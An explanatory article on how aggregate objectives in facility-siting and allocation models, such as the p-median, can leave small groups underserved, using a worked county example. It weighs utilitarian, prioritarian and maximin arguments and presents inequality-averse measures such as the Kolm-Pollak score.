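# Optimization objectives that underserve small populations in allocation systems

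## How an allocation model can leave out a small group

An allocation system divides something scarce among the people who need it. Election offices decide where to put polling places, transplant networks decide which patient to offer a donor organ, and transit agencies decide which stops a bus serves. Many of them use mathematical optimization. An analyst specifies the possible plans and a rule for scoring them, and a program called a solver looks for the plan with the best score.

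An allocation model usually scores a plan by adding up or averaging outcomes over everyone. Chen and Hooker (2021) note in their survey, *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, that such models typically maximize overall benefit or minimize total cost. This approach has merit because it counts everybody and favors plans that help many people. But when a group of people who share a need or a place is small, their outcomes barely change the total, so a plan can serve them badly and still score highest.

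### The parts of a model

An allocation model has decisions, an objective function, constraints and data. The decisions are the choices the planner can make, such as which buildings to open. The objective function is the number that the solver maximizes or minimizes, and an aggregate objective adds up or averages outcomes over everyone. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, whatever its score on the objective. The data are the populations, distances and costs that the model takes as given.

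*Optimal Consolidation of Polling Locations* (Schmidt, Buell and Albert, 2024) presents a model for election officials who have to close some of their polling places. The model selects which locations stay open, assigns each precinct to a location, and allocates equipment and other critical resources among them. Its objective is to minimize the extra distance voters must travel, and a constraint requires that most voters wait no longer than a preset limit, such as 30 minutes. This arrangement is a design choice, and a model that instead minimized waiting time and limited distance might well close different polling places.

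The standard siting model with an aggregate objective is the p-median model, which opens a fixed number of sites, p, so that average distance is as small as possible. The mathematician S. L. Hakimi defined it in 1964 and 1965, and ReVelle and Swain put it into a form that general-purpose solvers can handle in 1970. In the notation of Church and Medrano (2018), in *Location-allocation Modeling and GIS*, it reads:

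$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i \, d_{ij} \, x_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} x_{ij} = 1 \ \text{for every } i, \qquad x_{ij} \le y_j \ \text{for every } i \text{ and } j, \qquad \sum_{j} y_j = p, \qquad x_{ij},\, y_j \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $a_i$ is the number of people living at place $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance from $i$ to possible site $j$. The decisions are $y_j$, which equals 1 if the planner opens site $j$ and 0 if not, and $x_{ij}$, which equals 1 if the people at $i$ use site $j$.

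The model minimizes the total distance people travel, calculated by multiplying each place's population by the distance to the site its people use and adding up the results. The unit is the person-mile, which is one person travelling one mile. The constraints require every place to use exactly one open site and exactly p sites to open. The model needs no constraint sending people to their nearest open site, because any other assignment would raise the total.

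Dividing the total by the population gives the average, so the plan with the smallest total also has the smallest average. Church and Medrano give this as the main reason the model is popular with public planners, since a short average trip is one way to describe good access. Esri's *Location-allocation analysis layer*, a manual page for the company's mapping software, includes the p-median model as an option and describes it as "ordinarily regarded as more equitable" than the other options for libraries, health clinics and some other public facilities.

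### Three settlements and two sites

Suppose a county has 10,000 residents in three places. West has 6,000, East has 3,700, and a hamlet has 300. West and East are 3 miles apart, and the hamlet is 20 miles from each. The county can afford two sites, and residents of a place with a site travel 0 miles.

A site could stand anywhere along the roads between the three settlements. But Hakimi proved that there is always a best plan with every site at a node of the network. The nodes here are the three settlements, so we only need to check three plans.

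| Sites in | Who travels | Person-miles | Mean distance | Longest trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West and East | 300 hamlet residents, 20 miles | 6,000 | 0.60 miles | 20 miles |
| West and the hamlet | 3,700 East residents, 3 miles | 11,100 | 1.11 miles | 3 miles |
| East and the hamlet | 6,000 West residents, 3 miles | 18,000 | 1.80 miles | 3 miles |

West and East win, and it isn't close. The hamlet has 3% of the population and does all of the travelling.

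The second site goes to either East or the hamlet. Leaving East without a site adds 3,700 × 3 = 11,100 person-miles, and leaving the hamlet without one adds 20 per resident. The hamlet therefore gets the site only if it has more than 11,100 ÷ 20 = 555 residents. With 300 residents, it could be up to 37 miles away, nearly twice as far as it is, and East would still get the site.

The numbers are invented, but the same pattern occurs in real geographic data. In *What You Should Know About Location Modeling*, Daskin (2008) sited ten facilities for the 500 largest counties in the contiguous United States. The p-median plan has an average distance of about 135 miles, but the worst-placed county is 565 miles from its facility. *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* (Horton, Logan and colleagues, 2024) states that placing facilities to minimize the mean distance tends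 to leave some people many miles from service.

When there are many sites to place, the p-median model gives sparsely populated regions more sites per resident than dense ones, so it does not disadvantage a region merely for being sparsely populated. Gastner and Newman's *Optimal design of spatial distribution networks* shows that, in the best plan, the density of sites rises as the two-thirds power of population density. A region with one-eighth of the population density therefore gets a quarter of the density of sites, or twice as many sites per resident. This happens because additional sites bring diminishing returns. In a crowded city, the second-nearest site is hardly farther away than the nearest, so the planner can often remove one without adding much to anyone's travel distance. Gastner and Newman checked the result by using census data to place 5,000 facilities across the lower 48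 states, and the fitted exponent was 0.663.

The derivation, though, assumes that population density is nearly constant across the area each site serves. That assumption fails badly for a hamlet of 300 people 20 miles from anyone else, in a county with only two sites to allocate. The hamlet is underserved because settlement is uneven and sites are scarce, both of which are fairly common in counties that are closing facilities.

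### What the output shows

The solver labels the plan "optimal" and gives the county's analyst a mean travel distance of 0.60 miles. That mean combines 9,700 residents who travel no distance with 300 who travel 20 miles, but an official who reads the summary will probably picture a short walk. By this measure, the plan that serves the hamlet looks nearly twice as bad.

Gurobi, a commercial solver, reports the status "optimal" when it has found the best solution to the model as written, within numerical tolerances (Gurobi manual, *Optimization Status Codes*). The status describes only the arithmetic. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) points out that if an analyst swaps "minimize" for "maximize", the solver will return the worst plan and still label it "optimal".

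A model can leave out a small group without anyone deciding to. The county's model excluded the hamlet because someone asked for the shortest average trip and someone else fixed the number of sites at two. No one at the county proposed the exclusion, argued for it or voted on it. The limit on sites mattered as much as the objective function, since with three sites nobody would travel at all.

A single software setting can decide which community gets a site. On the same manual page, Esri notes that libraries and health clinics often have the software square each distance before adding them up, to avoid burdening a faraway minority. The hamlet's 20 miles then become 400, so leaving its 300 residents without a site adds 120,000 to the total, compared with 33,300 for East, and the hamlet gets the site. An analyst who never opens the menu with this setting leaves the hamlet out without knowing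 there was a choice.

### Four routes to neglect

The model leaves out the hamlet because its 300 people count for little in the total. Every person-mile counts the same, so a place's influence on the plan is its population times the distance at stake. Esri's software lets the analyst give a place extra weight. A weight of 2 would make the hamlet count as 600 people, above the break-even of 555, but the analyst would have to justify that weight.

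A group can also be left out because it costs a lot per person to serve. If each site costs $600,000, that is $100 per resident in West, about $162 in East and $2,000 in the hamlet, so a county with money for a third site may still spend it on something else. Across Daskin's 500 counties, seven facilities are enough to put 88.3% of the population within 300 miles of one, but covering everyone takes fourteen. Daskin describes this large increase as typical of real data.

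An allocation model can exclude people whose treatment is expensive even when it gives everyone equal weight. Chen and Hooker give the example of a clinic with a fixed budget and patients who differ in what their treatment costs and how many healthy years it adds. Suppose the budget is $100,000. One patient needs all of it and would gain five years, while ten others need $10,000 each and would gain one year apiece. A model that maximizes total healthy years would allocate the budget to the ten and exclude the patient who would gain the most.

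Sometimes the score measures the wrong thing. The Esri manual suggests weighting a ZIP code by the number of people in it or by their expected consumption. Expected consumption may suit a shop, but a clinic that used it would treat a poor neighborhood as if it had fewer people. Laufer and colleagues cite a well-known case from American health care, in which an algorithm predicted patients' future costs instead of their needs. It recommended extra care for too few Black patients because they had historically had less access to care. A group underserved in this way need not be small, and giving its members more weight may not help much if the score still measures the wrong thing.

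Finally, a model can leave out a small group because the group is missing from its data. According to Esri's manual, if the software can't match a place to the road network, it marks the place "Not Located" and leaves it out of the analysis. If the hamlet is dropped from the county's file, the mean distance falls from 0.60 miles to zero, the best possible score. Changing the objective function can't fix this, because the function is calculated only from places in the data.

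### Neglect, discrimination and error

Intentional discrimination requires someone who means to exclude a group. The hamlet could be left out without any such intent, but the model can't prove there was none. Laufer and colleagues distinguish careless omissions from deliberate ones with the example of a shirt company that minimizes textile costs and ends up buying from a factory with dangerous working conditions. The omission was deliberate if the analyst knew about the conditions and careless if not. The equations are the same either way, so telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the model, which in the county's case could include minutes and emails.

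They also warn that an analyst can make any decision the optimum of some model by narrowing the options enough and framing the objective in the right way. A county board with a grudge against the hamlet could ask for the two sites that give the lowest average distance, then cite the result as justification.

The software has not made a mistake either. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that write optimization code, sorts failures into two kinds. In a syntactic error, the program crashes or the solver determines that no acceptable plan exists. In a semantic error, the program runs and returns a number but violates the intent of the original problem, for instance because the language model misread a constraint. Semantic errors are much harder to catch. When a language model reviewed its own work three times on a benchmark of industrial problems, it fixed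 66.7% of the syntactic errors and 21.4% of the semantic ones.

If the county asked for the shortest average trip, its plan contains neither kind of error. Zhou and colleagues mark a program correct when its result matches the reference answer almost exactly, and 6,000 person-miles is the right answer, so this plan would pass. *ORPilot* (2026), a paper on a tool that also has language models write optimization models, proposes another check, in which a second language model compares the finished plan with the original description of the problem. That might catch a forgotten constraint, but there would be no basis for flagging the hamlet, because the description doesn't mention how far anyone may have to travel.

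The case is less clear if the county asked for "good access for residents" and the analyst turned that into a low average. One could then fairly call the plan a semantic error, meaning a correct solution to the wrong problem. But that assumes the county had a view on how to weigh 300 long trips against 3,700 short ones, and quite possibly nobody there had thought about it.

People disagree about what the county should do once somebody notices the effect on the hamlet. Those who favor maximizing the total think the West and East plan is right, since every other plan adds more travel than it saves. Others would build a penalty for inequality into the objective function so that long trips for a few people get extra weight, as they do in the p-center model, which minimizes the longest trip, and in the Kolm-Pollak score, which adds a penalty for unequal distances to the average. Advocates of guarantees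 would make a minimum level of service, or a reserved share, a constraint in the model and have the solver find the best plan that meets it. Some put procedure first and want the county to publish which trade-offs it made and whom they affected, and to let the hamlet's residents challenge the plan before someone with the power to change it.

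## The case for maximizing the total benefit

Moving the county's second site from East to the hamlet would add 5,100 person-miles of travel overall. People who favor maximizing the total would therefore keep the site in East, provided that miles are a fair measure of what residents lose. Every resident counts equally, wherever they live, and the county can't do more for the hamlet without doing less for a larger number of people with an equal claim. Those people are easy to overlook because each of them would lose only a little.

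The rule can also be stated in one sentence, and anyone with the data can check whether the county followed it. Exceptions are harder to check. Once the analyst gives the hamlet extra weight, residents of every settlement have a reason to ask for the same, and those with a lawyer or a friend on the county board will probably ask most effectively. A small group with no influence could end up worse off than under a plain sum. The plain sum protects such a group only if someone fixes the options and the measure of benefit before anyone knows who benefits.

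Maximizers can address inequality through taxes and transfers without changing the siting plan. Suppose each mile costs a resident $1. Each East resident is then $3 better off with the site in East than in the hamlet. Paying every hamlet resident $20 would cost each East resident about $1.62, leaving them $1.38 ahead and the hamlet no worse off than if it had the site. One tax system could do this for all of the county's decisions at once, whereas putting the site in the hamlet adds 5,100 person-miles of travel.

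The weak point is that somebody has to make the payment. An office that sites polling places usually can't send anyone a check, and $20 is not much use to a person who can't drive.

### Harsanyi's argument

The argument so far assumes that gains and losses to different people should be added together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, two of the classic defenders of utilitarianism, also assumed this. The economist John Harsanyi tried to derive it, first in 1953 and then in several later works.

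Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, begins by distinguishing personal preferences from moral judgments. Someone who prefers capitalism because he is wealthy under it is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, he would have to compare capitalism with socialism as if he didn't know what his position would be in either.

Harsanyi then makes this ignorance precise. In a society of n people, the chooser has the same chance, 1/n, of taking each person's place, and would acquire that person's tastes along with their circumstances. The chooser is also rational in the sense that decision theorists use, which means picking the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an outcome matters to the person who gets it, and expected utility is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability,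 summed. If $u_i$ is the utility of person $i$ under some plan, then

$$\text{expected utility} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,u_i = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n}{n}$$

If a self-interested person is equally likely to be anyone in a society, their expected utility is the society's average utility. They therefore choose the plan with the highest average, which for a fixed population is also the plan with the highest total.

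Someone about to become a random resident of the county has a 3% chance of a 20-mile trip under the West and East plan, or a 37% chance of a 3-mile trip if the hamlet gets East's site. The expected distances are 0.60 and 1.11 miles, the same as the means in the county's table, so someone who cares only about expected distance would choose the West and East plan.

The argument requires comparing utilities between people. Harsanyi, in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), argues that everyone does this all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, but admits that the comparisons are often wrong. For this reason, two well-informed utilitarians can disagree about a policy.

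The economist Amartya Sen raised a deeper objection, that the utilities Harsanyi infers from people's choices between gambles may not rise in proportion to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people have 5 units of well-being each with one in which the first has 10 and the second has none. Total well-being is the same in both, but if utility is the square root of well-being, total utility is 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one. A chooser who dislikes gambling with their own well-being will therefore favor the worse off, and only a chooser who is neutral about such gambles will maximize total well-being. This leaves a large gap in the argument, because someone can accept all of Harsanyi's steps, including adding up utilities, and still give the badly off extra weight.

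### Welfare and miles

Even someone who is neutral about risks to well-being has a reason to favor people who have little. An extra $1,000 usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, a pattern economists call diminishing marginal utility. If utility rises with the logarithm of income, the $1,000 adds between nine and ten times as much utility for someone who earns $10,000 as for someone who earns $100,000. Early welfare economists such as Edgeworth and Pigou defended progressive income tax on this basis, according to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, a critical account of their work. Harsanyi (1985) likewise valued economic equality for its effect on utility, and favored moderate redistribution that preserved incentives to produce.

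Maximizing total benefit can serve the worst off even without a fairness term. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) uses a model of aid in which each person has a welfare score between 0 and 1. Aid raises the score by a fixed amount, up to the cap of 1, and the planner can help only some people. The objective is the unweighted sum of the scores. Starting with the lowest score and working upward always achieves the highest possible sum, because people near the cap have less room to gain. But the model gives no special priority to the very poorest. Anyone far enough below the cap gains the same amount, so helping the moderately poor first would do just as well.

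A model that minimizes miles has no such tendency. It gives the twentieth mile of a trip the same weight as the first, although the first may be a pleasant walk and the twentieth may put the trip out of reach for someone without a car. A 20-mile trip is 6.7 times as long as a 3-mile trip, and East has 12.3 times as many residents as the hamlet, so the model puts the site in East. But if the long trip is more than 12.3 times as bad as the short one, putting the site in the hamlet produces the greatest total welfare. Squaring the distances, as Esri's software allows, assumes the long trip is 44 times as bad. A utilitarian who objects to the county's plan may therefore object only to using miles to measure harm.

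Diminishing marginal utility doesn't help people who are badly off but would gain little. In one of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia, but there is only one dose of an antibiotic. It would either restore an otherwise healthy patient to health or give a patient dying of cancer a few more months. Harsanyi would give it to the otherwise healthy patient. Transplant systems that rank patients by predicted benefit rest on similar reasoning.

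### Adding up losses across people

Harsanyi's 1975 article reviews *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the philosopher John Rawls objects that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. It makes sense for someone to endure a painful hour at the dentist for years of healthy teeth, because the same person gets the pain and the benefit. In the county, the hamlet's residents make the trips and East's residents get the benefit. Like Harsanyi, Rawls imagines people choosing principles without knowing their place in society, but he doesn't let them assign probabilities to the places. He concludes that they would judge a society by how its worst-off members fare (the maximin principle).

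Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. A person who judges each plan by its worst position is acting as if they were nearly certain to end up there. For the county, that would mean planning as though everyone were about to move to the hamlet, when the chance of living there is 3%. Harsanyi also thinks the complaint applies to both sides, since people who lose a life-saving drug to someone worse off have a grievance too. And the county is declining to give the hamlet's residents something they had no prior right to, which is different from using them as a mere means to East's convenience.

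These are good replies to Rawls's decision rule, but they do less to answer the worry behind it. Moehler (2018) reads Rawls's refusal to assign equal probabilities as a deliberate moral choice, meant to protect the separateness of persons. If that is right, a proof that starts from equal probabilities assumes what Rawls denies.

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek denied that numbers matter in themselves. He imagines six people who will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs a fifth of it. Taurek would flip a coin to decide who gets the drug, even if there were fifty people on the other side. If someone tells the one person that five deaths are worse than one, he can fairly ask for whom they are worse, since each of the five would lose only his own life and nobody would suffer all five losses.

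Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers that it makes sense to add up suffering. Someone who has fifty headaches suffers more than someone who has one, and perhaps more than someone who has a migraine. "More suffering" means the same thing when fifty people have one headache each. Parfit also rejects the charge that saving the five shows less concern for the one: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) grants Taurek that a loss doesn't grow when more people suffer it, but asks why the additional people's losses should count for nothing. Taurek's view seems too extreme to guide a public agency, and Parfit could think of nobody except C. S. Lewis who shared it.

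A more moderate position allows some losses to be added up but not others. T. M. Scanlon defended such a view in 1998, and *How should we aggregate competing claims* (Voorhoeve, 2014) developed it into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is what they stand to gain from help, and it is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would be without it. The planner discards every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing claim, then satisfies the greatest total of the rest.

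Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for which claims to discard. If you could save yourself from paraplegia or save a stranger's life, but not both, you may save yourself. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death, and preventing enough cases of it can outweigh saving one life. You may not let a stranger die to spare yourself a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a life. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, 63.9% gave this pair of answers. Only 4.1% gave the utilitarian pair, on which enough headaches would also outweigh the life. Voorhoeve cautions that the sample probably overrepresents people interested in the question.

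Critics object that Voorhoeve's principle makes the choice between two options depend on what else is available, because a claim that counts against small rivals can drop out when a larger one appears. A maximizer can also borrow Harsanyi's point against Rawls that anyone who crosses a street accepts a tiny risk of death for a modest gain. If ten million people would each accept a one-in-ten-million risk of death to avoid a headache, then every one of them would have chosen a policy that spares them all a headache but leads to about one death. Voorhoeve's principle forbids that policy once the planner knows who will die.

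The principle wouldn't necessarily help the hamlet. If a resident of East may reasonably put avoiding a 3-mile trip ahead of sparing a stranger a 20-mile one, all the trips count, and East may still be favored because more people live there. If the 20-mile trip meant missing dialysis, the 3-mile trips would not count, no matter how many there were.

### Whether losses even out

Taurek accepts one argument for saving the larger number. The residents of a volcanic island buy a rescue ship that may reach only one end of the island in time. If nobody knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, they can all agree to send the ship to the larger group, since that gives each person the best chance of rescue. This is close to Harsanyi's argument, except that the uncertainty is real. Taurek's argument fails if most people live in the north and a few live in the south, because the southerners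 know they are paying for a ship that will go north.

Supporters of maximizing total benefit often say that losses even out over many decisions, because people who lose from one decision gain from another. This depends on whether the same people lose each time. Suppose a county makes 20 decisions, and each one leaves out 3% of its 10,000 residents. If those 300 people are chosen at random each time, a resident is left out 0.6 times on average, but if they are always the same 300, each of them is left out all 20 times.

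| Who loses | Never | Once | Twice | Three or more times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 3% each time | 5,438 | 3,364 | 988 | 210 |
| The same 3% each time | 9,700 | 0 | 0 | 300 (all 20 times) |

If losses fall at random, 54% of residents never lose in 20 decisions (0.97²⁰), and hardly anyone loses often. If losses are fixed, the same 300 people lose every time. The average resident loses 0.6 times in both cases, so an average over all 20 decisions doesn't show the difference.

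The second row is more likely for the hamlet. The model includes the hamlet's small population and long distances whether the county is siting a polling place, a clinic or a bus stop. A rare medical condition can likewise disadvantage a patient in one funding decision after another. Some losses can never even out, since a patient who dies waiting for an organ won't benefit from the next decision.

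The hamlet might benefit from other spending, such as roads. Taurek considers this defense, that government favors the southerners on other occasions, and calls it a "mare's nest". Still, a county could test this claim by adding up what each settlement received over ten years.

If the same people turn out to lose every time, a maximizer has two good responses. The first is to compensate them. Parfit says that if a rescue service will always save five people rather than a sixth, the five should pay the sixth person's share of its cost. With sites at $600,000 each, excusing the hamlet's residents from their $120 shares would cost everyone else $3.71 each. The second is to score the decisions together. Being left out for the twentieth time is probably worse than being left out once. If the burden on each resident grows with the square of the number of losses, the county's total burden is about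 9,420 when losses are random and 120,000 when they always fall on the same people. A planner who scores each decision separately would miss this difference in total welfare.

### Evidence that would change the objective

A maximizer should change the county's objective if there is evidence that miles are a poor measure of the burden, but not merely because the hamlet's residents travel farther than everyone else. The county could compare how often people skip a clinic visit or an election when the trip is 3 miles and when it is 20, and find out what happens to those who stay home. If the long trip is more than 12.3 times as bad as the short one, the objective should count welfare lost instead of miles, and the site should go to the hamlet.

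If records showed that the same residents lose in decision after decision, that would be a reason to score those decisions together. If the case for the plan relied partly on a transfer, and the money proved never to have arrived, that part of the case would fail. The county would then have to pay the money or count the uncompensated loss in full. A maximizer would still add up benefits and losses after seeing this evidence. If the long trip turned out to be only ten times as bad as the short one, and the hamlet did well enough from the county's other decisions, the site would stay in East.

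## The case for an objective that penalizes inequality

If a 20-mile trip is only ten times as bad as a 3-mile one, a maximizer keeps the second site in East, because the harm totals 3,000 units for the hamlet and 3,700 for East. Someone who gives extra weight to the badly off can accept both totals and still choose the hamlet. If harm to a hamlet resident counts 25% more than the same harm to an East resident, the hamlet's total rises to 3,750 and it gets the site.

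### The priority view

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. He could move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. The first child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city. Nagel thought the city was the egalitarian choice, because helping the second child is more urgent even though the benefit is smaller.

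One possible reason to penalize inequality, which Parfit (1995) examines in *Equality or Priority?*, is that inequality is bad in itself. But a person who cared only about equality would be indifferent between everyone being equally well off and everyone being equally badly off, so most egalitarians also care about total well-being. Parfit sees no principled way to weigh equality against the total. He compares a world where everyone is at 150 with one where half the people are at 200 and the other half at some lower level, and finds it hard to say how low that level must be before the equal world is better. The "levelling down" objection is that if inequality is bad in itself, then harming the better off is in one way an improvement, even when it helps nobody.

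The priority view avoids this objection. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. What counts is a person's absolute position, so, as Rendall explains, helping the badly off is just as important whether or not anyone else is better off. In symbols, the planner maximizes

$$\sum_i g(u_i)$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s well-being and $g$ is a function that rises more and more slowly. If $g$ is the square root, moving someone from 9 to 10 adds 0.16 to the sum and moving someone from 99 to 100 adds 0.05. The same benefit counts about three times as much for the person who has less.

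In *On giving priority to the worse off* (1991), Parfit bases priority for the worse off on the diminishing moral importance of utility. This goes further than the diminishing marginal utility of money, because he stipulates that each unit of well-being is an equal benefit whoever receives it.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the priority view goes wrong when only one person is involved. Someone facing a risk to her own health may reasonably choose the treatment with the best expected result. A stranger who followed the priority view in choosing for her would pick a safer treatment than she would, even though no one else has a claim at stake. Parfit (2012) replied in *Another defence of the priority view* and discussed whether acts that affect one person differ morally from acts that affect several. McCarthy defends the principle behind the view but argues that the view fails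 on ethical and conceptual grounds. The single-person objection has little bearing on siting, where a gain for one group nearly always means a loss for another.

The priority view is also hard to apply in practice because it concerns how well off people are, while a siting model includes only how far they travel. If the hamlet consists of wealthy retirees with good cars and East is poor, a model that gives extra weight to long trips will favor the hamlet even though its residents are better off.

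### Putting the longest trip first

The simplest way to favor the worst off is to ignore everybody else. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025) describes the maximum distance anyone travels as one of the simplest measures of equity in siting, and the p-center model makes it as small as possible. The model has the same decisions and constraints as the p-median model, plus a new variable $z$ for the longest trip:

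$$\text{minimize} \quad z \qquad \text{subject to} \quad z \ge d_{ij}\,x_{ij} \ \text{for every } i \text{ and } j$$

This is Rawls's maximin principle applied to distance. It rules out West and East, but it gives the same score to the two plans that serve the hamlet, since the longest trip is 3 miles in both. The plan under which 3,700 people make that trip is better than the one under which 6,000 do, but a solver could return either and label it optimal.

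Leximin is a refinement that compares the worst-off person under each plan, then the next worst off if those are tied, and so on. Under both plans, at least 3,700 people travel 3 miles. The 3,701st person travels 3 miles if West has no site but doesn't have to travel if East has none, so leximin favors the plan with sites in West and the hamlet. This breaks the tie only if the analyst lists residents individually. If the analyst lists settlements instead, the distances are 3, 0 and 0 miles under both plans, and the tie remains.

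Both rules would keep a site in the hamlet if one person lived there. That would place a heavy burden on 3,700 others, and the same problem arises outside siting. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study programs that give scarce places to the people whom a predictor identifies as most likely to need them. Their maximin rule favors the group with the fewest successful placements per member. If the predictor has very little information about one group, most places given to that group go to people who don't need them, so the group stays at the bottom and the rule gives it still more places, in extreme cases nearly all of them.

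A planner can compromise by mixing the longest trip with the average. The p-centdian model, which Halpern introduced in 1976, minimizes

$$\gamma \times \text{longest trip} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{mean trip}$$

for a chosen $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The county would give the hamlet a site at any $\gamma$ above about 0.03. But the formula takes in only two facts about a plan. Horton and colleagues construct a case in which three people travel 0, 80 and 100 miles under one plan and 40, 40 and 100 under another. The mean is 60 and the longest trip is 100 in both, so the mixture can't tell them apart at any setting, even though the second plan shares the travel more evenly.

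### One number for an unequal distribution

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure that uses everyone's outcome. It is based on the income that, if everyone had it, an independent judge would consider exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. Economists call this income the equally distributed equivalent. Suppose one person has 10 units, another has none, and the judge values each income at its square root. The average square root is 1.58, which is also the square root of 2.5, so the equivalent is 2.5 each. The mean is 5, so this judge would give up half the total to eliminate the inequality. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) considers Atkinson's use of explicit value judgments the great merit of his method.

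Alpha-fairness is a family of objectives built on the same idea. The planner maximizes

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i^{\,1-r}}{1-r}$$

or the sum of the logarithms of $u_i$ if $r = 1$. Most authors write α for $r$, but the Kolm-Pollak score uses that letter for something else. A small gain counts $2^r$ times as much for someone who has half as much as another person. At $r = 0$ the planner maximizes the total. At $r = 1$ the best plan is the one with the largest product of everyone's benefits (proportional fairness), and as $r$ grows without limit the formula approaches maximin. For groups competing for scarce places, Bachmat and Livni Navon show that their version of proportional fairness limits how much of the total a planner can lose, whereas maximin does not.

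These formulas are meant for benefits, and applying them to distances gives long trips less weight when the analyst wants to give them more. With square roots, a 20-mile trip counts as 2.6 times as bad as a 3-mile one, compared with 6.7 times for the plain distances. Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, correct Atkinson's formula for harms by raising each quantity to a power greater than 1. Esri's software can do this by squaring the distances. In the county, any power above 1.32 gives the hamlet the site.

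The Gini coefficient, probably the best-known measure of inequality, has a different flaw. It measures how unevenly people travel but not how far. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. With sites in West and East, 97% of residents travel nowhere and the rest travel equally far, which gives a coefficient of 0.97. The coefficient is 0.63 with sites in West and the hamlet and 0.40 with sites in East and the hamlet. An analyst who minimized it would thus choose East and the hamlet, which sends 6,000 people on a 3-mile trip, over West and the hamlet, which sends only 3,700, because the coefficient falls as more people make the same trip. Worse, minimizing it can favor levelling down. If the county moved both sites to a spot 25 miles by road from every settlement, the coefficient would fall to 0, although every resident would travel farther than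 under any other plan.

Analysts usually deal with this by adding the mean to the objective, but they must then decide how to weight each term, a problem Parfit found no principled way to solve.

### Deriving the Kolm-Pollak score

The Kolm-Pollak score is also an equally distributed equivalent, stated in miles. Sheriff and Maguire derive it from a risk-averse chooser who, as in Harsanyi's argument, is equally likely to become any resident. They add two main conditions. If everyone's trip gets longer by the same distance, the score must rise by that distance. The ranking of outcomes for one group must also not depend on how everyone else fares. Together these imply that the badness of a trip of $z$ miles takes the form $e^{-\kappa z}$, where $\kappa$ (kappa) is negative. Each extra mile is then worse than the one before by a fixed percentage, about 5% if $\kappa = -0.05$.

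The score $K$ is the distance that, if everyone travelled it, would be as bad as the average of the actual trips:

$$e^{-\kappa K} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i\,e^{-\kappa z_i} \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i\,e^{-\kappa z_i}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the total population, $a_i$ the number of people living at place $i$, and $z_i$ the distance they travel.

Kappa depends on the unit of distance, so a value that suits miles is wrong for kilometers. The analyst therefore chooses a pure number, the inequality aversion $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), which is negative for burdens and typically lies between −0.5 and −2. The formula then converts it with a scaling factor:

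$$\kappa = \alpha\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_i a_i z_i}{\sum_i a_i z_i^2}$$

When a trip gets 1% longer, the badness of one more mile rises by $|\kappa| z$ percent, which varies with the length of the trip. Sheriff and Maguire want this percentage to be close to a constant, $|\varepsilon|$, for everyone, so they derive the formula for α by minimizing the sum of squared gaps between $\kappa z_i$ and $\varepsilon$ over all residents.

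When $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, $e^{-\kappa z}$ is nearly the straight line $1 - \kappa z$, and the score approaches the mean, which the p-median model minimizes. When $\varepsilon$ is a very large negative number, the longest trip largely determines the score. If a share $s$ of the population makes that trip, the score is close to the longest distance plus $\ln(s)/|\kappa|$. The second term is negative and approaches zero as the aversion grows, so the score approaches the maximum, as in the p-center model.

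A solver would struggle with this formula as it stands, because the decisions about who uses which site appear inside an exponential. Horton and colleagues get around the problem by fixing κ beforehand. The logarithm and the constants then have no effect on which plan is best, so the model can minimize the sum inside the brackets. And since each place uses exactly one site, only one of its $x_{ij}$ equals 1 and the rest are 0, which means that

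$$e^{-\kappa \sum_j d_{ij} x_{ij}} = \sum_j e^{-\kappa d_{ij}}\,x_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is linear, so an analyst can calculate every $e^{-\kappa d_{ij}}$ before starting the solver and use it in place of $d_{ij}$ in an ordinary p-median model. The largest case Horton and colleagues tried, New York City with 249 million variables, therefore took about as long as the p-median version. By contrast, they cite tests in which a solver could not always minimize the Gini coefficient for 60 places and ten sites within two hours.

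They also argue that the score is the only measure with all six properties that researchers in environmental justice require when comparing a single benefit or burden:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | The score stays the same if two people swap distances. |
| Population independence | Planners can compare communities of different sizes. |
| Scale dependence | The score reflects how far people travel as well as how unevenly. |
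| Principle of transfers | The score improves when some travel shifts from a badly placed person to a well-placed one. |
| Mirror property | Plans rank the same whether the analyst measures a burden or the matching benefit. |
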